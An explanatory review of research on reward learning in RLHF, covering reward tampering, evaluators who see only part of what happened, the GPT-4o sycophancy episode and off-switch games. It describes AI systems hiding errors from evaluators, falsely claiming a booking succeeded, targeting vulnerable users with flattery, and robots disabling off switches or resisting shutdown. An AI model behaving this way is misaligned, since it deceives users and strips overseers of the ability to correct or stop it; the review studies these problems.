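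Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use uncertainty to change the policy updates. Their reward model, UARM, predicts a range for each score and adjusts the width on held-out data so that 90% of true scores fall inside. A wide range counts as noise, and UARM shrinks the values that DeepSeek's GRPO gives to noisy answers:

$$\tilde A_i=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma_s}$$

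Here $r_i$ is one answer's score, $\mu$ is the group's mean, $\sigma_i^2$ is the noise in the score, and $\sigma_s^2$ is the group's variance minus the average noise.

Pan and colleagues illustrate the need for this with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, and a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20. The four scores average 9, so ordinary GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one an advantage of +1.66, and training favors padding.

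UARM would only partly solve this problem. The group's variance is about 44. Suppose the padded answer has a noise variance of 160 and the others have almost none, so the average noise variance is 40 and $\sigma_s^2$ is 4. The padded answer's value drops to about +0.13, as intended. But the mean stays at 9, so the good answer still falls below it, and its value goes from −0.15 to −0.5. Training would then discourage the good answer more strongly than before. A mean that gave less weight to noisy scores might avoid this.

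UARM's measured gains are in predicting scores. Each method was tested on the half of the test answers it was most certain about. UARM explained 54.3% of the variation in scores on one dataset, compared with 52.7% for the best alternative, and 98.5% compared with 95.5% on another. Pan and colleagues also claim in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but they trained no policy in their experiments. They acknowledge that the ranges may become unreliable if the policy moves far from the data used to set them, which is where exploits are most likely.

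### Choosing whom to ask

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Stuart Armstrong and colleagues study agents that can influence the reward function they are learning. They point out that if an agent maximizes its reward while still learning it, human feedback becomes a target of the optimization.

Suppose a household robot takes its goal from whichever owner it asks first. It can predict that Maria will say "clean" and Tom will say "garden." Its expected reward is 10 for cleaning and 4 for gardening, because it is better at cleaning. A robot that plans to maximize whatever reward it ends up with will ask Maria, and so choose its own goal. Maria's answer is honest and the reward model records it accurately, so more data or a better model would not help.

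Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*. A process is *unriggable* if the agent cannot push it toward a reward it prefers. In symbols, if $\hat R$ is the reward function that the process ends with, then its average must be the same under any two policies:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R\mid\pi]=\mathbb{E}[\hat R\mid\pi']$$

The robot's process would meet this condition if the robot thought each owner equally likely to say cleaning or gardening and could not find out before asking. The odds would then be even whichever owner it asked. If the owners disagreed, its choice of whom to ask would still determine the task, so it would still influence the outcome but could not steer it toward either task.

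The stricter condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the right reward depends only on facts about the environment that the agent does not control. The agent's observations $h$ then serve only as evidence about which environment $\mu$ it is in:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

For example, the designer could decide that the goal is whatever Maria wants. If the robot thinks cleaning and gardening are equally likely, and earns nothing for the wrong job, then cleaning without asking is worth 5 on average. Asking her first is worth 7, the average of 10 for cleaning and 4 for gardening. The robot now gains by finding out what Maria wants, not by asking whoever is likely to give the answer that earns the most.

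An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the converse also holds, on average, if the set of possible environments is large enough. The household example gives an idea of why. If the robot might live in a house where it can overhear the owners' views before it asks, it can aim its influence again.

CHAI's assistance game is uninfluenceable by design, because the human's reward parameters are drawn at random before the game starts. But somebody has to supply $P(R\mid\mu)$, the rule for which facts determine the right reward. This rule is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behavior cannot justify assumptions of this kind. If the robot's work changes what Maria wants, as when a well-kept garden makes her a keen gardener, the designer also has to decide which of her preferences count.

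An agent has less opportunity to rig ordinary reward learning than the household example suggests. The 2017 algorithm credited an action with the predicted reward that soon followed it. Changes to the reward model came later, so training gave the agent little reason to influence them. An agent that planned across many updates to the reward model would have more reason to do so.

### Protecting the reward from tampering

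An agent might also change the reward without going through people, by altering the code, sensor or record that produces it. In 2019, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed that an agent judge every plan by its *current* reward function, including plans that would change that function. For example, a cleaning robot might be able to rewrite its reward function to give itself 1,000 points a step. If it judges that plan by its current function, which rewards clean floors, it has no reason to carry it out, because the rewrite wouldn't clean any floors.

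The same rule can make the robot resist legitimate corrections, since a robot with a new goal would also clean fewer floors. Everitt and colleagues considered an agent that plans as if its current reward will never change. This agent has no reason to resist a correction, but it also does nothing to prepare for one.

Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind proposed *decoupled approval* in 2020. The agent takes one action but asks for feedback on another, sampling both independently from its policy. Suppose it works half the time and tampers with the feedback the other half, and tampering changes every score to 10. An honest judge would score working 1 and tampering 0.

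| | Average score for work | Average score for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| Feedback on an independent action | 5.5 | 5 |

In the second row, tampering inflates the scores of both actions equally, so the result depends on the honest judgments. But the advantage of work has shrunk to 0.5, while the scores jump between 0 and 10, so learning needs more feedback. The judge must also say how good an action would be without seeing its consequences, which is the kind of judgment that Silver and Sutton want to avoid. The method also fails if an agent can raise the score for tampering alone, because it relies on the tampering affecting all answers alike.

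### Testing whether feedback keeps pace

The two laws for feedback give very different forecasts. Suppose developers want to take a policy to a KL divergence of 20 instead of 10. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, the square root of the KL divergence at the peak grows in proportion to the number of reward models, so about 41% more of them would be enough. Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence of roughly $\ln(pM)$, so developers would need about 22,000 times as many comparisons. The first forecast assumes that each new reward model is as accurate around the current policy as the first was around the original one. The second assumes that nobody uses the policy's progress to choose what to compare.

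An experiment could show which is closer to the truth. Researchers would train policies of several sizes, give each the same total number of human comparisons, and vary how many times they retrained the reward model. A separate panel, with plenty of time and no part in the training, would judge the answers. The researchers would then measure how many new comparisons it takes, for each further unit of distance a policy moves, to keep the predicted reward in line with the panel's verdicts. If that number stays level as policies move further and grow larger, a predictable amount of feedback can keep the reward model accurate. If it climbs steeply, stronger optimizers will need more labels than people can realistically supply.

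There is little evidence so far on stronger optimizers. Gao and colleagues compared policies of only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, which is mildly encouraging. But they considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves may not hold for models that can.

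## Can people judge what they are asked to reward?

In 2017, a simulated robot hand that was being trained to grasp an object learned instead to move between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was holding it. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the people judging the clips could estimate depth.

Both sides of a long dispute can use this story. DeepMind argues for reward modeling on the assumption that evaluating is easier than doing, and in this case evaluating was easier once people had a better view. Critics reply that the reward depended on what people thought they saw rather than on actual grasping, so training favored anything that looked like a grasp. The white lines also helped only because the researchers had noticed the trick themselves.

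### What the evaluator doesn't see

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out the effects of training when evaluators see only part of what happened. Evaluators of language models are often in this position. For example, people who rate an answer from ChatGPT usually haven't seen the web pages it drew on.

In their model, the evaluator sees observations $o(\tau)$ of a trajectory $\tau$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B$ about which trajectories could have produced them. The evaluator then judges the run by its average return under that belief:

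$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau'\sim B(\cdot\mid o(\tau))}\big[G(\tau')\big]$$

Even with unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF trains the policy to maximize $G_{\text{obs}}$, which is how good the run looks, instead of the true return $G$.

Their main example is an assistant that installs software while the evaluator reads the log. Suppose it has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can now try to install a second package, which adds 10 points if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The assistant can also hide a failure by suppressing the error messages, which subtracts 1 more point. If the log doesn't mention the second package, either the assistant never tried to install it or it tried, failed and hid the errors. An evaluator who thinks a hidden failure is 10% likely values such a log at 1 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.4 points.

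The table compares the assistant's options for two chances of success, with the best option in each column in bold.

| Chance of success | What the assistant does | True average | How it looks with 10% suspicion | How it looks with 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Stops after the driver | 1 | 0.4 | −4.4 |
| 60% | Tries and logs errors | **5** | 5 | **5** |
| 60% | Tries and hides errors | 4.6 | **6.8** | 4.8 |
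| 20% | Stops after the driver | **1** | 0.4 | −4.4 |
| 20% | Tries and logs errors | −1 | −1 | **−1** |
| 20% | Tries and hides errors | −1.8 | **2.5** | −1.3 |

If the evaluator is trusting, the assistant learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the assistant makes the evaluator overestimate how well it performed.

A suspicious evaluator prevents this but creates another problem. If the installation will probably fail, the assistant should stop, but the evaluator would take the missing log entry as a sign of a hidden failure. So the assistant tries anyway and logs the errors. This is *overjustification*, in which a policy gives up true reward to avoid looking worse than it is. A doctoral student does something similar by describing last week's work in such detail that the meeting has no time left for planning the next steps.

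No level of suspicion gives the right result in the 20% case. A hidden failure looks exactly like stopping, and a success looks better, so trying while hiding errors always looks better than stopping. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if the policy that looks best is not truly the best, it must have at least one of the two faults. The proof assumes that each situation always produces the same observation. The result also applies to DPO.

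If the designer knew exactly what evaluators believe when they read a log, the learning procedure could correct for those beliefs. In four toy tests where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy, a corrected version chose the right one three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. But designers rarely know what evaluators believe, and some questions would stay open even if they did. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so an evaluator's comparisons of logs cannot show whether they would mind the suppression.

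### Three minutes to check an answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human evaluators on two tasks. In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to read and test a model-written program.

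The researchers knew the correct answers. For the reading task, several people had worked them out without a time limit, and each programming problem had an average of 34 tests. Evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions per task. The outputs came from models before and after RLHF, and evaluators did not know which model had produced each one.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

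| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they were not putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, the models improved and were much less misleading when wrong.

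The reading experiments, however, have a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the passages to about 480 tokens during training. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86–88% as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage, so training had almost no way to reward correct answers, though it could still reward persuasive arguments.

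Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, using full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. The original team's first author told them that the reward model had no passage because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. But those judges had other aids.

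Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations. The original measurements still show that people approved many wrong answers from these models, but they don't show that a properly built RLHF system would produce such models. The reading experiments are better understood as an extreme case of the theory by Lang and colleagues, in which the reward model had no access to the facts and training mainly improved appearances. The programming result deserves more weight, though it is based on ten students, and the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

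### Feedback from users

Micah Carroll, one of the critics, had co-led an experiment in which training on approval made models much worse. The critics accept that such training gives models an incentive to mislead people, but they question how much models mislead paid annotators, as opposed to users.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a safety-trained language model of 8 billion parameters. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback. After each round, the team trained the model on the conversations that these simulated users had rated especially high or low.

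In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users discussed a temptation such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage users who wanted encouragement.

The harmful behavior appeared even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their background and gave everyone else appropriate advice. In a made-up example, suppose honest advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 30% of vulnerable ones, while encouragement gets one from 20% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable ones. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets more approval by encouraging only the vulnerable users.

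| Policy | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 21.4% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable 2% | 80.2% |

Encouraging only the vulnerable users earns the most approval, but the total is just 1.2 points higher than giving everyone honest advice. A developer tracking the average would see a small improvement.

The remedies had mixed results. Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training mix, did little to reduce the harm, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear).

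It is hard to say how often this would happen in practice, because the users were simulated and the team wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful advice. Paid annotators are also harder to target, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its output.

### The GPT-4o update

Five months after Williams and colleagues published their experiments, a milder version of the problem appeared in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

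In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the effect of the thumbs ratings alone is unknown.

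OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a weak check on the new reward because it relied on much the same evidence as the reward did, including thumbs ratings. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in a trial too.

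By Sunday, April 27, early usage and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It then promised several changes:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
- Problems with honesty, reliability or personality could block a release, even if user data looked good.
- Expert testers' impressions would count for more, and some updates would go through an additional trial with volunteers.
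- Training would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction.

Long-term satisfaction is probably harder to win with flattery, but it still measures whether people are pleased. The other changes add evidence that does not depend on users' approval. OpenAI's quick reversal is mildly encouraging because it shows that people can notice flattery across many conversations even when they reward it in single answers. However, people may never notice a hidden error in a program this way.

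### Helping people judge

DeepMind's recursive reward modeling was meant to address this problem by having AI systems help people judge. In 2021, OpenAI tried a related idea for summarizing books. A model summarized short sections and then summarized those summaries, so people could judge each step without reading the whole book. But someone who reads only the section summaries can't tell what the summaries left out.

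OpenAI tested an early version of its critique-writing models, from 2022, on subtle, misleading errors. Wen and colleagues note that most work on assistance lacks such tests. CriticGPT, a later version from 2024, looked for bugs in code. According to Jain and colleagues, it did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

Jain and colleagues tested fact-checking on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Their AI checker judged 87.7% correctly, compared with 75.1% for an average person. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts for just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

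The team then gave people various kinds of help from the checker on the same doubtful sentences. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested help from a version of GPT-4 on harder questions. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right.

| Task | Help that people received | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking doubtful sentences | Search results and quotations | Rose from 69.3% to 73.3% |
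| Fact-checking doubtful sentences | The above plus reasoning, verdict and confidence | No significant change |
| Fact-checking doubtful sentences | One case for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" | No significant change |
| Fact-checking after more practice | Search results and quotations | No significant change |
| Fact-checking after more practice | Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Fell |
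| Specialist questions with two possible answers | GPT-4's arguments for both answers | No overall gain, but better where GPT-4 was wrong |
| Long answers that people could check online | GPT-4's guidance on how to research them | No overall gain |

Quotations helped because people could use them without adopting the checker's conclusion. They improved accuracy where the checker was right and did not significantly reduce it where the checker was wrong. A verdict with reasoning helped even more where the checker was right, but people relied on it too much where it was wrong, which roughly canceled out the gain. The whole system reached 91.3% accuracy when it used the majority verdict of people who had seen the quotations.

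With practice, people working alone improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and by that later round the quotations no longer added any benefit. Assistance therefore needs to be retested as evaluators improve.

Looking things up can also increase misplaced trust. In Recchia and colleagues' online research task, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their own research, even when the answers were wrong.

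Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a more optimistic experiment from 2022, in which people who talked with a language model did better than people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This gives good scores even if people can't catch the model's mistakes, and the advantage shrinks as models learn the facts that people know.

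### Hiding the answer from the evaluator

None of these tests of assistance trained a model to win the approval of the people receiving help. Wen and colleagues did train models on a stand-in for people's approval, but their evaluators had no AI assistance. An experiment that trained a model to win approval and gave its evaluators AI assistance could do much to settle the dispute.

A test of people's judgment would need tasks whose answers the experimenter knows but the evaluator does not. Researchers call a version of this *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between the evaluators' and that of experts who can check the result. Suitable tasks include programs with secret tests and questions about long documents that experts have read in full. The model must receive enough information to answer correctly, which it did not in the reading experiments.

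Researchers would train three copies of the model: one on judgments people made unaided, one on judgments they made with assistance, and one on the hidden answers. During training, they would measure each copy's accuracy and how often people approved its wrong answers. If the copy trained on assisted judgments became nearly as accurate as the one trained on the answers, and people approved no more of its mistakes than before, assistance would have made evaluation reliable enough for that task. If approval kept rising after accuracy stopped improving, the critics would be right about that task.

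The results should also be better than those from accepting whatever the model says, and researchers should repeat the test with stronger models. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which an AI adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. When the adviser was stronger, judges agreed with it more often and were less accurate.

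## Does uncertainty about the reward lead a machine to defer?

People who cannot reliably judge a machine's work may still want to stop it when something looks wrong. Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. But a machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal (fetching coffee, in Russell's example) once it is off. CHAI's main safety claim is that a machine that is unsure of its reward has a reason not to disable its off switch, even if nobody programs it to obey.

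### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to a human. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot can do one of three things:

- *Act at once*, bypassing the human. This is worth $U$.
- *Switch itself off.* This is worth 0.
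- *Propose the action and wait.* The human then either allows the action, which is worth $U$, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

A rational human allows the action if $U$ is positive and switches the robot off if $U$ is negative. Waiting is therefore worth whichever is larger, $U$ or 0, and on average

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\ \geq\ \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The right-hand side is the value of the better option, acting or switching off. Waiting can't be worse than either, because $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ or 0. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

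Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −5 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 8 − 1 = 7 on average. Letting the human decide is worth 8, 1 point more, because the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad.

This gain depends on why the human presses the switch, and the robot has to treat that choice as evidence about the reward. If lightning shut the robot down 20% of the time whenever it waited, regardless of what the action was worth, waiting would be worth only 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, and the robot would do better to act.

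### Humans who make mistakes

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$, waiting is worth

$$0.8(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 10+0.2\,\varepsilon\cdot(-5)=8-9\varepsilon$$

The robot stops deferring once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. A robot that is certain of $U$ has even less reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is optimal for such a robot only if the human is perfectly rational.

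They consider this reasonable in some cases. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of how well it is driving.

They also consider people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ follows a normal curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

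$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows the action, and its slope $\pi'(U)$ measures how closely the human's choice follows the action's value. $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty, and the second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

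Making the robot as unsure as possible to encourage deference makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable to its owner when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty reduced this value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The game also assumes a single round and no penalty for asking. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines what happens without these assumptions. In the example above, waiting is worth only 1 point more than acting, so a question that takes up 1 point's worth of the human's time removes the advantage. A robot that is switched off also can't learn or help in later rounds, so a robot that expects to earn more than 5 points in those rounds does better to bypass a human who considers only the current one.

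### Should a robot always obey?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a person who sometimes gives the wrong one. The robot can either follow each order or infer what the person wants from the orders so far and act on that. If its model of the person is correct, inferring never does worse on average than obeying, and it does better unless the person is perfectly rational. A robot that infers obeys less as it learns, until it follows an order only when the order is the best one.

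Milli and colleagues see this as a reason to let robots disobey eventually. A car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, but not let a child turn on manual driving by accident. They still want robots to err on the side of obedience for now, because the result changes if the robot's model is wrong. In their simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did well.

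"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proposes a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for a while and checks whether it would have followed each one if that order had been the first it received. A robot with the right model and a suitable method of inference nearly always would. If the robot often would not, its model probably lacks something, and it should keep obeying.

### Fully updated deference

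Even when there is only one decision and the human rarely errs, the robot's incentive to defer weakens as it learns. In the table, the values stay at +10 and −5, and only the robot's confidence that the action is good changes.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, if the human never errs | Human error rate at which deference ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.00 | 8.00 | 11.1% |
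| 95% | 9.25 | 9.50 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 9.85 | 9.90 | 0.5% |

If the robot has learned the right thing, this does little harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worry about a robot that will end up with the wrong goal however much it learns. They call this the problem of *fully updated deference*.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the dispute with an imagined AI that has three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer rushes to switch it off. The AI can now rule out blue paperclips but can't tell which of the other two theories is right. CHAI argues that the AI should let the programmer switch it off, because people will then pursue what they actually want, which is probably better than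 having the AI guess.

MIRI points out that the AI could instead resist being stopped, keep studying people until it knows which theory is right, and then act on that theory. Suppose its designers accidentally built it to make paperclips in people's favorite color. It is uncertain about the color and can learn it from people. Once it has, people have nothing more to teach it that it cares about, so it has no reason to let them stop it.

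The same option exists in the numerical example. A robot that disables its switch, learns $U$ by itself and then decides whether to act gets $8-c$, where $c$ is the utility it loses by investigating. If the human errs 5% of the time, waiting is worth 7.55, so the robot prefers to investigate whenever $c$ is less than 0.45. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information, but they had warned that a robot with other sources might disable the switch first and learn afterwards.

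According to the essay, Russell replies that the AI would still let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper. The AI starts with a weak opinion about what people want and converges gradually as evidence comes in. Russell also rejects the complaint that CHAI has only replaced the problem of writing down human values with the problem of writing a rule for learning them. He points out that people can write a procedure for finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, and prove it correct, even though nobody can write down the root from memory. Yudkowsky agrees that the rule is probably much simpler than the values, but he objects that a machine whose rule leads it to the wrong values is no easier to stop than one with the wrong values built in.

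The dispute depends on whether the true reward function is among those the robot considers. If it is, and the robot interprets people correctly, evidence brings the robot closer to what they want, and they have less need to stop it. If the true function is missing, evidence makes the robot confident in the best of several wrong answers. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is that behavior alone cannot show that a robot is interpreting people correctly, so it is hard for designers to be sure that evidence will bring the robot closer to what people want.

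### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which an ordinary programming mistake removes a robot's incentive to defer. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one whose value depends on an unknown parameter $\theta$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is worth 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and −50 if $\theta$ is 1. In 10% of cases, the robot's code has a plus sign where it should have a minus sign, so the robot calculates the value as 54 instead of −50 when $\theta$ is 1.

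A robot with the error is still uncertain about $\theta$, but the risky action looks better to it than the safe one for either value. It has no reason to obey an order to shut down, because no value of $\theta$ makes shutting down the better choice. The robot loses 50 points in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human would do better not to use the robot.

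Carey then has the robot shut down on command whatever it calculates. The human can now ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average. However, a faulty robot will avoid the place where the command works if it can. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because it then shuts itself down even when it is working properly. A reward exactly equal to what it expects to lose by shutting down makes it indifferent, but then it will avoid the switch for even a tiny gain.

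Carey also finds a gap in the test that Milli and colleagues propose. If the robot's software records two different actions as the same one and always carries out the worse of the two, the robot will seem to predict the human's orders perfectly, pass the test, and then do the wrong thing indefinitely.

People want an off switch for when something else has gone wrong, so it is not enough to answer that any method fails if someone implements it badly. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and a robot that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a design could fit within CHAI's framework, though he does not provide one.

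### Robots that know more than the human

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that a perfectly aligned robot may bypass a perfectly rational human.

In their main example, a human wants to delete files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot knows whether the deletion code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

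| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, a human with version 1.0 refuses, because running the code would be worth −1 on average. A human with version 2.0 accepts. The average payoff over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The robot does better if it runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new. The human can then infer from the question that the code is new, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

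The simplest remedy is for the robot to tell the human which code it has. The human would then run the code only in the two good cases, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the robot can communicate everything it has observed. If it can communicate only part of this, always deferring may not be optimal. They construct games in which allowing the robot one extra message changes its best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

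Giving the human more information can also make the robot defer less. In a variant of the game with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the robot always waits if the human sees only the first digit. If the human sees the full number, the robot's best policy is to run one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, so both players do better as the game measures it. But Garber and colleagues point out that people may prefer a robot that waits if the payoffs leave out some of what they care about, which is possible.

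In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) give conditions that guarantee a robot in an assistance game will shut down when it should. The conditions include that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows everything the human has observed. The second would be hard to meet outside a small game.

### Assistants that hide information

A human also needs to see what is happening before deciding whether to stop it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an assistant that shares the human's goals would ever hide something from the human.

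In one of their examples, the best assistant does the opposite and reveals its errors. It tries to install a package on a machine that keeps no log by default, and has a 50% chance of success. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the package is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, the human should not run it, so the result is 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the human runs the experiment only after a success, for an average of 0.5. Lang's RLHF-trained assistant, by contrast, learned to hide its errors.

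However, Emmons and colleagues find three reasons to interfere:

- *Passing on information.* A human is choosing among ten versions of a package, and only the assistant knows which ones work with the other software. If it can't say so, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list.
- *Learning what the human prefers.* An assistant wants to know whether someone prefers machines with graphics chips, but only ordinary machines are available. It falsely labels one as having a graphics chip and watches which one the person picks.
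- *Making a decision easier.* A long manual page tells the human which of two settings is better and by how much, while a short summary gives only the better setting. A person who errs more when the stakes look small may do better with the summary.

The last effect is small in their example. The better setting is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. Under the standard model of human error, a person who reads the full page averages 3.86, while one who reads the summary averages 3.93.

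The first two reasons disappear if the human and the assistant can freely tell each other everything. Filtering the list is also harmless if the human knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions, since the human then learns more from the filtered list than from the original. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. In the false-label example, the assistant deceives someone to serve them better, which many people would not accept. The game penalizes deception only if the designer includes a preference for honesty in the reward.

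### A single reward estimate, or direct training

Despite these difficulties, an uncertain robot has some reason to wait that a robot with a single reward estimate lacks. Suppose ordinary reward learning gives the action in the first example its average value of 7, and the policy is trained on that number. If people stop the action 20% of the time, the policy earns 7 by acting and 5.6 on average by waiting, just as it would if lightning caused the interruptions. It learns to avoid interruption if it can, unless something else in the reward favors waiting. A reward model that also estimates its own uncertainty doesn't change this by itself, because the policy must also be able to learn from the human's decision.

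However, developers can reward waiting directly. If raters prefer a model that asks before it deletes files, an ordinary reward model will score asking highly. The policy then doesn't need to work out whether the human is likely to be right. This avoids the 11% threshold, but the learned habit may fail in situations unlike those the raters judged. The policy may also learn to ask only when someone is likely to check.

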